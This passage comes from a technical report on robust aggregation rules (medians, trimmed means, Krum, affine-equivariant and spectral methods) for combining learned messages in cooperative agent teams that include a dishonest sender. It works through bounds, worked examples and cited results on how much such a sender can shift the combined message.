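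For a team of five, mixing makes the guarantee worse. The factor 8f/(n − f) equals 2, so the median's bound rises from 7.1 to about 16. With one dishonest sender, mixing improves the median's bound only when n is at least 11.

These are only bounds, and mixing five messages can work better than they suggest. Take the first section's honest messages, (1, 4, 2), (2, 7, 3), (4, 6, 8) and (5, 3, 7), with the dishonest message (5, 7, 8) that gave the median its largest error. Mixing replaces each message with the average of itself and its three nearest neighbours. The first becomes (3, 5, 5), the second (3, 6, 5.25), and the other three all become (4, 5.75, 6.5). Their median is (4, 5.75, 6.5), which is 1.95 from the honest average, compared with 2.45 without mixing. However, mixing raises the trimmed mean's error from 1.37 to 1.48. A dishonest sender who knew about the mixing might also choose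 a more harmful message.

### Total spread or widest direction?

An error that is small relative to the total spread can still matter a lot to the receiver. In the earlier case with many messages of length 64, a fifth of them dishonest, the median shifts by 0.32 in every entry. The whole shift is 2.5 and the honest spread is 8, so the ratio is only 0.32. But if the receiver's network responds only to the sum of the entries, that sum shifts by 20, which is 2.5 times its standard deviation of 8 across honest messages.

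To control every direction at once, the measure of spread has to be the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance in the widest direction. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) uses this stricter measure because its workers add random noise to every entry to protect private data. The noise adds d equal terms to the trace but only one to the largest eigenvalue. In its analysis, the coordinate-wise and geometric medians have an extra dimension factor in their error bounds. Searching for the subset of messages whose covariance has the smallest top eigenvalue avoids this factor.

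The effective rank r of the honest messages is the trace of their covariance matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue. It converts an error bound based on total variance into one based on the variance in the widest direction. If a rule has coefficient κ, its error is at most √(κr) standard deviations in that direction, and the message length d does not appear in this bound.

Three kinds of message with 64 entries show the difference, again with many Gaussian messages and a dishonest fifth:

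- If all 64 entries vary independently with variance 1, the effective rank is 64 and the median shifts by 2.5.
- If 60 entries are the same in every honest message and four vary independently with variance 1, the effective rank is 4 and the shift is 0.64, as it would be for a message of length 4. An entry on which all honest senders agree adds no error, because the output stays within the honest range.
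- If all 64 entries vary but only as multiples of one number, so that the messages lie along a line, the effective rank is 1. With variance 1 along the line the shift is 0.32, as for a single number.

Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Robust Estimator of the Mean Vector*, list rates that still seem to depend on the message dimension d. With the largest eigenvalue of the covariance fixed at 1, they give the coordinate-wise median a squared error of order r/n + ε²d. The sampling term depends on the effective rank r, but the term for dishonest messages depends on d. For Gaussian messages the second term can be tighter. Each entry shifts in proportion to its own standard deviation, so the squared shifts add up to order ε² times the trace, which is ε²r. The two versions agree when the honest messages have equal variance in every direction, since then r = d.

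### Four honest messages fill at most three directions

In a small team, the number of honest messages limits the effective rank of the messages actually sent. The deviations of the n − f honest messages from their average sum to zero, so they span at most n − f − 1 directions, and the trace is at most n − f − 1 times the largest eigenvalue. For five messages with one dishonest, the effective rank is at most 3, even if each message has 4,096 entries. The median's error is then at most √3 ≈ 1.7 times the standard deviation in the widest direction, and the trimmed mean's error is at most one such standard deviation.

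Three entries are enough to reach the median's limit. Suppose the honest messages are (−1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). Their average is (0, 0, 0), and their variance is 1 in every direction. The honest values are tied in each entry, so a dishonest sender who sends (1, 1, 1) breaks all three ties and moves the median to (1, 1, 1). The median is then √3 ≈ 1.73 from the honest average, while the trimmed mean, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is 0.58 away.

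This ceiling is consistent with the √d growth in the previous section because the error is now compared with the spread of the sampled messages. If four honest messages have 64 standard normal entries, the trace of their covariance matrix averages 48. That variance lies in at most three directions, so the widest has a variance of about 16 or more, although the distribution that produced the messages has variance 1 in every direction. The trimmed mean's typical error of 3.0 under the earlier attack is therefore less than one standard deviation of the sample in its widest direction, but three standard deviations of the distribution. The distribution's spread is probably more relevant to the receiver's actions, since its network has learned from messages at many time steps and has adapted to that spread.

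So the effective rank of the distribution of learned messages matters most, and there seem to be no published measurements of it for cooperative teams. Das and colleagues found that a message of one number did almost as well as one of 64, which suggests that their traffic task needs few directions. But senders with 64 numbers available may still vary their messages in many directions that the receiver ignores, and the median's error would grow with all of that variation.

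A designer could measure the effective rank from logged messages by computing the covariance matrix of the teammates' messages at each time step, averaging these matrices over many steps, and dividing the trace of the average by its largest eigenvalue. Pooling the messages from all steps into one covariance matrix would be misleading, because it would include shifts shared by all teammates' messages from one step to the next. These shifts add no error, since the median and the trimmed mean shift by the same amount.

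## Do the coordinates of a learned message mean anything?

A single entry of a learned message often has no meaning by itself. If a team averages its messages, many encodings of the same information lead to the same behaviour, and training doesn't favour any one of them. The plain mean works equally well with all of them, but the coordinate-wise median gives different results for different encodings. Some design choices, such as applying a nonlinear function to each entry, make the entries less arbitrary, though that doesn't always make the median more accurate.

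### Changing the encoding without changing the behaviour

Suppose the last layer of each sender's network multiplies a vector h of internal features by a matrix A, so the message is m = Ah. The receiver averages the messages and multiplies the average by a matrix W, and its later layers use only the result. The encoding can then change as follows:

1. Choose any invertible d × d matrix R, such as a rotation.
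2. Replace A with RA in every sender. Each message m becomes Rm.
3. The average of the new messages is R times the old average, because multiplying every message by a matrix and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first.
4. Replace W with WR⁻¹. The receiver now computes WR⁻¹ × R × (old average), which equals W × (old average), as before.

Almost every number in every message has changed, but the team takes the same actions and earns the same reward. The training objective is therefore the same for both encodings. The same steps work when the receiver uses attention, as long as the signatures and queries that set the attention weights don't change.

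Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, make this argument about the residual stream, the vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, show something similar for networks that learn to predict the encoding of one part of a scene from another part. If such a network predicts perfectly, every invertible re-encoding of it also predicts perfectly.

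If the receiver takes a coordinate-wise median, step 3 fails. The median of the re-encoded messages is generally not R times the old median.

### Three honest messages

Suppose three honest teammates send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each entry has the values 1, 0 and 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). Now measure the same messages along three other perpendicular axes, each of length 1:

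| Axis | First message | Second message | Third message | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −2)/√6 | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.82 | 0.41 |

Multiplying each axis by its median and adding the results gives the output in the original coordinates. The first axis contributes (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the second contributes nothing and the third contributes (1/6, 1/6, −1/3), so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

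The average of the three messages is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in any axes. The first median is 0.58 away from it and the second is 0.41 away, although all three teammates were honest. With the axes (1, 1, 1)/√3, (0, 1, −1)/√2 and (−2, 1, 1)/√6, the median is (0, 0.5, 0.5). The median therefore leaves out the third teammate's message in the second set of axes and the first teammate's in the third set. With three messages, the trimmed mean with b = 1 is the median, so it gives the same outputs.

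The first output, (0, 0, 0), also lies outside the triangle whose corners are the three messages. The entries of each message, and of any weighted average of the messages, sum to 1, but the entries of this median sum to 0. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) proves with the same three vectors that the coordinate-wise median can leave the region that the inputs span. Each entry of the median stays within the range of the honest values, but those ranges form a cube, and the triangle is only a thin slice of it. A receiver trained on averages of such messages may never have received an input like (0, 0, 0), so its response could be unpredictable.

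### Which rules tolerate which changes

A rule commutes with a change of encoding if re-encoding the messages and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule and then re-encoding its output. The table shows which changes of encoding each of five rules commutes with. Rotations here include reflections.

| Rule | Shifting all messages | Rotation | Rescaling single entries | Any invertible matrix |
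|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Coordinate-wise median | yes | no | yes | no |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | yes | no | yes | no |
| Geometric median | yes | yes | no | no |
| Krum | yes | yes | no | no |

Stretching an entry stretches its median by the same factor, because the order of the values doesn't change. The median also changes in the same way as the data when the entries are reordered or their signs are flipped, as *The quarter median* (2022) notes, but not under every rotation. *Orthogonalization of multivariate location estimators* (Grübel, 1996) describes this dependence on the choice of coordinates as a drawback of an otherwise highly robust estimator.

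The geometric median and Krum use only the distances between messages. Rotating the messages preserves these distances, but rescaling one entry does not. *Computing the Oja Median in R* (2016) makes this point about the geometric median. For Krum, take the earlier messages (1, 4, 2), (2, 7, 3), (4, 6, 8), (5, 3, 7) and the dishonest message (5, 7, 8). Krum outputs (4, 6, 8), but if the senders multiply the third entry by 3 and the receiver divides it by 3 afterwards, Krum outputs (5, 3, 7). The coordinate-wise median is (4, 6, 7) in both cases.

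So neither group of robust rules commutes with every re-encoding that a team using plain averaging could have learned. A rule that commutes with all invertible matrices and shifts is called affine equivariant. *Bayesian Inference on Multivariate Medians and Quantiles* (2019) describes a standard way to make a median affine equivariant, which needs more than d + 1 messages.

Rotating the axes does not change the worst-case guarantees, because rotations preserve lengths. The bounds that Allouah and colleagues prove for the median hold in any rotated axes, and so does the limit of one honest spread for five messages with one dishonest. If R also stretches some directions, the bounds apply to distances in the stretched coordinates, and the error can be larger after the receiver maps the output back to the original coordinates.

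### Do separately trained networks differ by a rotation?

If the axes are arbitrary, networks that train separately should end up with different ones. Several experiments support this, though none involved a team that exchanges learned messages.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with hidden states of 512 numbers, each trained from a different random seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy's hidden states. This is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features. It reconstructed another copy's hidden states badly, and in most layers did worse than always guessing the average hidden state. McCann then used one batch of data to find the rotation that best mapped the second copy's hidden states onto the first's. After this rotation, the same autoencoder recovered 85% to 99%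 of the variance.

The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations. They were only about 7% closer to the nearest reordering of the entries than to no change, which is about what a search over reorderings would find for a random rotation. This matters because a reordering alone would not cause problems for the median.

The fitting method can only return a rotation or a reflection, so the evidence is how well the autoencoder worked afterwards. Rotation didn't account for everything, since the activity of individual features in the two copies still had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the models are small.

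Reinforcement learning is a closer comparison, since an agent's encoder passes a vector to its controller much as a sender passes a message to a receiver. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) trained agents separately on a car-racing game and connected one agent's encoder to another's controller. For agents trained on the same green background, the combination scored 175 on average. Fitting a single matrix and shift to translate between the two agents' vectors raised the score to 822. In a lunar-landing game, translation raised the score from −413 to 19, compared with 221 for an agent with its own encoder and controller. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that landing is sensitive even to small mismatches.

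It is less clear that the difference is only a rotation:

- *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) uses only orthogonal maps, meaning rotations and reflections, to connect parts of identical networks that had trained separately. It found such maps without any paired examples, and they gave accuracies similar to those of maps fitted on 1,024 pairs.
- *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) found that a general linear map with a shift aligned image autoencoders better than an orthogonal map, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 against 0.90 on handwritten digits. It concludes that these networks differ by more than rotations.
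- Zhang and colleagues trained two networks on photographs of the same toys from angles 160 degrees apart. A linear map explained 89% of the variance between their encodings. But it still explained 62% after they had scrambled the pixels, so a high figure is partly easy to get. The paper also gives two very different figures for ImageNet photographs, 87% and 49%.

Two training runs could therefore produce teams that behave the same with the plain mean but differently with the median. Teammates that train together at least share one encoding, but agents that train separately may not. Liu lists a common latent space, or one that the agents can be aligned to, among the conditions under which language-model agents do better exchanging internal vectors than text.

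### What can make some axes special

**Nonlinear functions.** Suppose the sender applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each entry before sending. Rotating the message then no longer corresponds to a simple change of the sender's weights, because rotating before the ReLU and rotating after it give different results. Reordering the entries or multiplying an entry by a positive number still corresponds to such a change. McCann lists the same two symmetries for the neurons of a ReLU layer.

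The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean commute with reordering and rescaling the entries, so these arbitrary choices do not affect how they combine the messages. Krum and the geometric median do depend on the scale of each entry. If the sender uses tanh, which squeezes each entry into the range −1 to 1, the only arbitrary changes left are reordering and sign flips, and all five rules commute with those.

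**Fixed ranges and rounding.** Limiting the range of each entry also breaks the symmetry. If entries must lie between −1 and 1, as in the system of Yu and colleagues, the message (1, 1) is allowed, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which is not. Rounding has a similar effect. If senders round each entry to a whole number to save bandwidth, (0.4, 0.4) becomes (0, 0). If the message is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (0.57, 0), which rounds to (1, 0), and rotating back gives (0.71, 0.71). The effect shrinks as the rounding gets finer. Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained language model with 200 million parameters, and its loss hardly changed, so ordinary floating-point rounding mattered very little.

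An optimiser can treat some axes differently even though the training objective doesn't. If the teammates share one network, the receiver computes WA × (average of h), so the objective depends on W and A only through their product. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studies training problems of this form. Under plain gradient descent, rotating the initial weights rotates the weights at every later step in the same way. So when the initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers, every rotated version of the final network is equally likely.

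Adam, a very common optimiser, doesn't have this property. It divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. To compute this estimate, it squares each entry separately, which commutes with reordering and sign flips but not with rotation. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition. Both members of a pair computed the same function at the start, but one had some of its internal weights rotated. Under Adam, they drifted apart at the first step by about 10,000 times as much as two copies that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, a matrix that the rotation should have left unchanged differed by 56% between the two. Under gradient descent, the pairs differed by no more than the tiny perturbation would explain.

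Other papers also find that Adam's performance depends on the choice of axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* reports that Adam trains transformers worse after random rotations of the parameter space. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) finds that even small rotations of the data can turn Adam's advantage over gradient descent into a disadvantage.

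In large transformers, a few entries of the hidden state can be up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 entries sometimes took extreme values in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would usually spread over many of the d entries, with about 1/√d of its size in each.

Elhage and colleagues tested for this with kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, which equals 3 for a normal distribution. If the axes are arbitrary, the entries of a hidden state should look like draws from a normal distribution. In the trained model the kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Removing the axis-dependent part of the network's normalisation step didn't get rid of the extreme values, so they suspected that the Adam optimiser was the cause.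 Singh's experiments make that explanation more plausible because they show that Adam is sensitive to the choice of axes, but they didn't measure these extreme values.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version in which each layer read and wrote through its own fixed random rotation. It reached essentially the same loss, and the kurtosis of its residual stream was almost exactly 3. So the special axes seem to be a by-product of training that the model doesn't need.

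This evidence is compatible with McCann's random-looking rotations. Developers normally train language models with Adam or a close variant, so Adam's sensitivity to axes does not seem to make most entries line up between runs. McCann's test could miss a few special entries, because two or three matching axes out of 512 would change the distance to the nearest reordering by less than 0.1 out of about 30.

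### What special axes would do for the median

Special axes would make the median's behaviour more repeatable, because the median treats equivalent versions of a team alike if they differ only by reordering, sign flips and rescaling of message entries.

Meaningful coordinates would not necessarily make the median more accurate. When honest messages are Gaussian and dishonest senders push every entry the same way, the median's total shift depends on the honest messages only through the trace of their covariance matrix. Rotation doesn't change the trace, so the total shift is the same in any set of perpendicular axes.

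When messages are not Gaussian, the choice of axes can matter a lot. Suppose four honest teammates send (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and a fifth sender is dishonest. The honest average is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and the honest spread is 0.87. At least three of the five values in each entry are 0, so the median is (0, 0, 0, 0) whatever the dishonest sender sends. The receiver gets none of the information in the four honest messages, and the error is always 0.5.

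The median can also be taken along the axes (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. All four honest messages have the value 0.5 on the first axis. On each of the other axes, two have 0.5 and two have −0.5. If we take the midpoint of each tie, the median of the four honest messages is exactly the honest average. But a dishonest fifth sender can break all three ties by copying the first teammate's message, (1, 0, 0, 0). The median is then that message, and the error is 0.87, which is one honest spread and the median's worst case.

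In this example, taking the median along the axes that keep the teammates' reports separate protects it from the attacker but also discards every report. Using the other axes preserves the reports when everyone is honest but gives a dishonest sender more influence. The same trade-off may apply to the large entries in transformers if they are rare signals from one teammate, but not if every honest message shares them.

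When a team trains with the median in place, re-encoding the messages by a rotation usually changes the receiver's input and the reward, so training could favour axes that suit the median. But it is not guaranteed to find them, particularly if every teammate is honest during training.

Designers can use logged messages to test whether the axes matter for a particular team. One option is the kurtosis test, but its reference value is below 3 for short messages. If the axes are arbitrary and kurtosis is measured from zero, the reference value for messages of length d is 3d/(d + 2), which is 2.5 when d = 10. A more direct test is to apply several random rotations to the messages from one time step, take the median after each rotation, and rotate the medians back. If these medians differ by much less than the spread of the honest messages, the choice of axes matters little for that team. There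 seem to be no published results of either test for cooperative teams.

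## Can a rule ignore the choice of coordinates and still resist a dishonest sender?

If the number of messages n is at most d + 1, where d is the message dimension, no rule can ignore the choice of coordinates completely and still resist a dishonest sender. The only rule that commutes with every invertible re-encoding is then the plain mean, which one dishonest sender can move anywhere. Rules that commute with rotations but depend on the scale of the coordinates can resist a dishonest sender. A receiver with a record of honest messages from training can use it to choose a sensible scale.

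### Tyler's theorem

The statistician David Tyler proved the result about the plain mean in 2010. It concerns affine equivariant rules, which commute with every shift and every invertible matrix. It assumes that the messages are in general position, which for n ≤ d + 1 means that they form the corners of a simplex. A simplex is a triangle for three messages, a tetrahedron for four, and the higher-dimensional equivalent for five. The proof has three steps:

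1. The output must lie in the flat region that the messages span. If it didn't, we could apply the map that doubles every point's distance from that region. The map moves no message, so the rule must give the same output, but it does move the output, which is a contradiction. The output is therefore a weighted sum of the messages, with weights that sum to one.
2. For any reordering of a simplex's corners, some invertible affine map carries it out. That map leaves the set of messages unchanged, so it must leave the output unchanged too.
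3. Swapping two messages swaps their weights. The output stays the same only if the two weights are equal, so every weight is 1/n.

Step 3 assumes the receiver ignores who sent which message, but using the senders' identities doesn't help, because an affine map can turn any five messages in general position into any other five. The weights must then be the same for every set of messages, and any sender with a nonzero weight can move the output anywhere.

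None of the five messages (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) stands out. Multiplying the fourth entry of every message by 1,000 turns the last one into (0, 0, 0, 1000), which looks like an obvious outlier. An affine equivariant rule has to treat both sets the same way, so it cannot single out the outlier.

*Some facts about functionals of location and scatter* (Dudley, 2006) credits earlier work by Obenchain with a related result that holds for any number of messages. If d is at least 2 and a rule commutes with every matrix, including those that aren't invertible, then the rule is the plain mean. Such a rule has to give the same answer whether it adds two entries before or after combining the messages, and the median doesn't. If three messages have the values 1, 0, 0 in one entry and 0, 1, 0 in another, both medians are 0, but the sums are 1, 1, 0 and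 their median is 1. A receiver whose first layer compresses 64 numbers into 8 uses a non-invertible matrix, so taking a robust average before that layer generally gives a different result from taking it afterwards, however large the team.

### Tukey's median on five messages

Tukey's median, the point with the greatest depth, is affine equivariant, so Tyler's theorem applies to it. The tie in depth described earlier occurs because the messages are the corners of a simplex. Any cut through a point inside the simplex has at least one corner on each side, and some cut through that point has exactly one corner on one side. Every point in the simplex therefore has depth 1/n, or 0.2 for five messages. The tie begins at d = n − 1, so for five messages Tukey's median is not unique from d = 4 onward.

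At d = 3 it does single one out. Five points in three dimensions always split into two groups whose convex hulls (the sets of all weighted averages of their members) meet. In the first example, the honest messages are A (1, 4, 2), B (2, 7, 3), C (4, 6, 8) and D (5, 3, 7), and the dishonest message is E (103, −45, 5). The line from B to D crosses the triangle ACE at about (3.8, 4.6, 5.4). Any cut through that point has a member of each group on each side, so the point's depth is 0.4. The point is 1.0 from the honest average, compared with 1.4 for the coordinate-wise median and 0.9 for the trimmed mean.

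The crossing point is also always a weighted average of honest messages, because the single dishonest sender is in only one of the two groups and the other group is entirely honest.

### The convex-hull condition

In distributed computing, Byzantine vector consensus requires this guarantee. Each of n computers holds a d-dimensional vector, up to f of them are faulty, and the honest ones must agree on a vector in the convex hull of the honest vectors. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, prove that when messages arrive in synchronised rounds, this is possible if and only if n is at least both 3f + 1 and (d + 1)f + 1. The 3f + 1 condition is needed because faulty computers may send different messages to different receivers. A single receiver that combines its own messages needs only n ≥ (d + 1)f + 1.

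The earlier five messages of length 4 show why the second condition is necessary. The receiver doesn't know which sender is dishonest, so its output must lie in the convex hull of every group of four messages. If the sender of (1, 0, 0, 0) is dishonest, the other four messages all have a first entry of 0, so the output's first entry must be 0, and the same argument makes every other entry 0. But if the sender of (0, 0, 0, 0) is dishonest, the output's entries must sum to 1, so no vector meets all of these requirements.

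| Message length d | Messages needed with one dishonest sender | Dishonest share must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 12 | 9% |
| 32 | 34 | 3% |
| 64 | 66 | 1.5% |
| 4,096 | 4,098 | 0.02% |

With five messages, one of them dishonest, d can be at most 3. A larger team doesn't raise this limit if the dishonest share stays the same, because the condition requires that share to be below 1/(d + 1). When the condition holds, Vaidya and Garg find a suitable point with linear programming. For five messages of length 3, the program has 23 unknowns and 40 constraints, so it is easy to solve.

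Staying in the convex hull does not guarantee a small error. Suppose that in the first example E copies A's message, (1, 4, 2). A's message is then the only point in the convex hull of every group of four, so the receiver must output it, with an error of 3.7. The coordinate-wise median of the same messages has an error of 2.4, and the trimmed mean has an error of 1.2. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023) relaxes the convex-hull condition partly to get closer to the honest average.

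The share 1/(d + 1) also appears when there are many messages. *Statistical Barriers to Affine-equivariant Estimation* (Chen and Cherapanamjeri, 2023) proves that no rule can guarantee a finite error once the dishonest share reaches this value, if the honest distribution is assumed only to have a mean and a covariance matrix. The paper measures error by Mahalanobis distance, the largest number of honest standard deviations the error spans in any direction, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

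A simplex again shows why. Suppose that d = 4, that honest messages are equally likely to be at any of four corners of a simplex, and that a fifth of all messages are dishonest and sit at the remaining corner. The receiver sees all five corners equally often and can't tell which one is false. Honest messages have no variance perpendicular to the face they lie on, so any output off that face is infinitely many standard deviations from their mean. No point lies on all five faces, so every output has this infinite error for at least one choice of the false corner.

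Below that share, Chen and Cherapanamjeri show that the worst-case error is of order √(dε) standard deviations, against √ε for the best rules under ordinary distance, a factor of eight at d = 64. *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) is more optimistic, stating that affine equivariant rules can survive the replacement of almost half the messages when d is less than n. The two results are compatible because surviving means only that the error stays finite, and the classical results behind the second claim require that honest messages don't bunch together on lower-dimensional faces.

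### Asking for less

Xiang and Vaidya (2016), in *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus*, tried three ways to weaken the convex-hull condition so that fewer messages would be enough.

The first relaxation is to check only k entries at a time. With k = 1, the output only has to stay within the honest range in each entry, which the coordinate-wise median does at any message length. But with k = 2, it still takes (d + 1)f + 1 messages. The second relaxation is to allow the output to lie up to a fixed distance outside the convex hull. This doesn't reduce the number of messages either, since the honest messages can be so far apart that the fixed distance is negligible.

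The third option works. If the output's allowed distance from the honest convex hull grows with the distances between honest messages, four or more messages are enough to handle one dishonest sender at any message length. The rule takes the convex hull of each group of n − 1 messages and outputs the point whose distance to the farthest of these hulls is smallest. If the messages form a simplex, this point is the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside it. For n between 4 and d + 1, the output's distance from the honest convex hull is less than 1/(n − 2) of the largest distance between two honest messages, or a third of it for five messages.

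For the same four honest messages from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is always off by 0.5. If the dishonest sender sends (0, 0, 0, 0), the sphere's centre has 1/6 in every entry and is 0.17 from the honest average. If the dishonest sender instead copies the first teammate's message, the rule outputs that message, which is off by 0.87. Since the rule uses distances, it commutes with rotations but not with stretching, so Tyler's theorem doesn't apply to it.

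Milentijević and Schmid (2026), in *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity*, replace the convex hull with the smallest ball that contains the honest messages. This requires only n > 3f, whatever the message length. The receiver draws the smallest ball around every group of at least n − f messages and looks for a point that lies in all of the balls. Such a point may not exist, but they prove that if every β of the balls share a point, multiplying each radius by √(β/(β − 1)) gives all the balls a common point.

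With five messages, one of them dishonest, any four of the groups have a message in common, so the radii need to grow by only 15%. The output is then within 1.15 radii of the centre of the honest ball. Milentijević and Schmid prove a looser limit of 2.45 radii, which covers agents that repeat the process over many rounds. A ball allows a lot of error, though, because it extends equally in all 64 dimensions, even if the honest messages vary in only three.

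### Choosing a distance

The geometric median, Krum and minimum-diameter averaging also rely on distances. Minimum-diameter averaging finds the n − f messages whose largest pairwise distance is smallest and averages them. When one of five messages is dishonest, its error is at most half the largest distance L between two honest messages. If the chosen group includes the dishonest message, it omits one honest message, and the error is a quarter of the distance between the dishonest message and the omitted one. That distance is at most 2L, because the dishonest message is within L of the honest messages in its group, and each of these is within L of the omitted one.

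These rules resist a dishonest sender because they rely on the raw scale of the coordinates, so stretching one entry can change their output, as it did for Krum. In the first example with the subtler dishonest message (5, 7, 8), minimum-diameter averaging drops A's message and keeps the dishonest one, with an error of 1.95. If the senders had learned to send the second entry three times as large, and the receiver to divide it by three, the rule would drop D's message, with an error of 1.03.

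Using distances doesn't remove the dimension factor either. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the geometric median's error can also reach order ε√d when the dishonest messages all lie far off in the same direction. Each message in effect pulls the geometric median towards itself with the same force, and the balance of these forces determines the shift. If a fifth of a large number of messages are dishonest and the honest ones are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the shift is about 0.26√d. At d = 64 this is 2.1, compared with 2.5 for the coordinate-wise median.

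The original coordinates are sometimes worth keeping, because a noisy channel might corrupt single entries instead of whole messages. If each entry of a 64-number message has a 2% chance of corruption, only about 27% of messages arrive intact, so usually fewer than half of the five messages are clean. The coordinate-wise median still works well, because it fails in an entry only if at least three of the five values there are corrupt. The chance of this happening anywhere in the message is about 0.5%. A rotation would spread each bad entry over the whole message. *Cellwise Outliers* concludes that affine equivariance can't be reconciled with robustness to errors of this kind.

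### Rescaling by recorded honest messages

A receiver can choose its distance using honest messages from training:

1. Record the teammates' messages over many steps of training in which all of them are honest.
2. Compute their covariance matrix at each step and average over the steps, as for the effective rank.
3. When new messages arrive, use the inverse square root of this matrix to rescale them, so that honest messages vary equally in every direction.
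4. Apply a rule that commutes with rotations, such as the geometric median, and undo the rescaling on its output.

In the earlier example with d = 2, honest messages have variance 9 along the diagonal (1, 1) and variance 1 across it. The message (6, 6) is 8.5 from the mean and (3, −3) is only 4.2 away, so (6, 6) looks more suspicious by ordinary distance. After rescaling so that both directions have variance 1, the distances are 2.8 and 4.2, and (3, −3) looks more suspicious.

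Applying any invertible re-encoding before or after this procedure gives the same result, provided that the receiver re-encodes the recorded messages too. The recorded covariance changes along with the messages, so after rescaling, the old and new versions differ only by a rotation, and the geometric median rotates with its inputs. Tyler's theorem doesn't forbid this because it covers only rules that use nothing except the n messages, while this procedure also uses the recorded messages as outside information about what is normal.

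Five honest teammates give four independent deviations from their average at each step, so at d = 64 the estimate needs at least 16 steps to have some variance in every direction. For Gaussian messages, getting the variance in every direction right to within about 20% takes about 6,400 deviations, or 1,600 steps. Neighbouring steps in a game tend to be alike, so the recording would have to be longer.

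Messages with occasional very large values need more data. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization* (Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli, 2020) relies on a sample size large enough to keep the variance of the ordinary samples below 1.5 times its assumed limit in every direction. With d = 64 and the paper's tolerance set to 0.2, that is about 78 million samples, although constants in such proofs are usually much larger than practice requires. Another option is Tyler's shape matrix, which uses only the direction of each message from the centre. It remains meaningful even when the variance is infinite (*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, 2026).

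Rescaling can also increase the error in the original units. Suppose four of 64 entries have variance 1 and the other 60 have variance 0.0001. With many messages, a fifth of them dishonest, the geometric median shifts by about 0.5, because the honest messages vary almost entirely in four directions. After rescaling, they vary equally in all 64, and the median shifts by 2.1 standard deviations in whichever direction the dishonest senders choose. If they choose one of the four entries with variance 1, the error is about four times what it was. Adding a small constant to every variance before rescaling limits this effect. It also ensures that the inverse exists when the recorded messages never varied in some directions.

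The recorded covariance goes out of date if the senders' networks keep training, since their encoding can drift, or if a teammate with a separately trained network joins. It is also unreliable in situations that didn't come up in training. If honest messages had a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction and a teammate honestly reports something new that lies 1 from the mean in that direction, the message is ten standard deviations out, and the rule will discount it as it would a lie.

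Updating the estimate from live messages would keep it current, but in a five-message team the dishonest sender would then supply a fifth of the data. Dümbgen and Tyler show in *On the Breakdown Properties of Some Multivariate M-Functionals* that Tyler's shape matrix breaks down when a share 1/d of the data is dishonest, and that the harmful data lie near a line or another low-dimensional region. A sender that always sends multiples of one vector could therefore ruin the team's estimate once d is 5 or more. They also mention affine equivariant estimators that tolerate almost half the data being dishonest, but at the time only approximate algorithms existed, and only for short vectors. It is safer to fix the estimate at the end of trusted training and record a new one whenever the team retrains.

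## How does spectral filtering remove the dependence on dimension?

Spectral filtering finds the direction in which the received messages vary most and removes the messages that lie furthest out along it. Dishonest messages can't move the mean far in any direction without increasing the variance in that direction, so the shift they can cause without being detected depends on the dishonest share ε but not on the message length d. The receiver must know how much honest messages normally vary, and the guarantees require many more than d messages.

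### Why a large shift shows up in the variance

Let Δ be the distance between the average of the honest messages and the average of the dishonest ones. The plain mean of all n messages lies on the line between these two averages, at a distance εΔ from the honest one.

Now measure each message's position along that line. The variance of these positions is

(1 − ε)h + εg + ε(1 − ε)Δ²,

where h is the variance within the honest group and g the variance within the dishonest group. The last term comes from the gap between the groups. Since g can't be negative, and the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is at least the variance along any line,

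(εΔ)² ≤ ε/(1 − ε) × (largest eigenvalue − (1 − ε)h).

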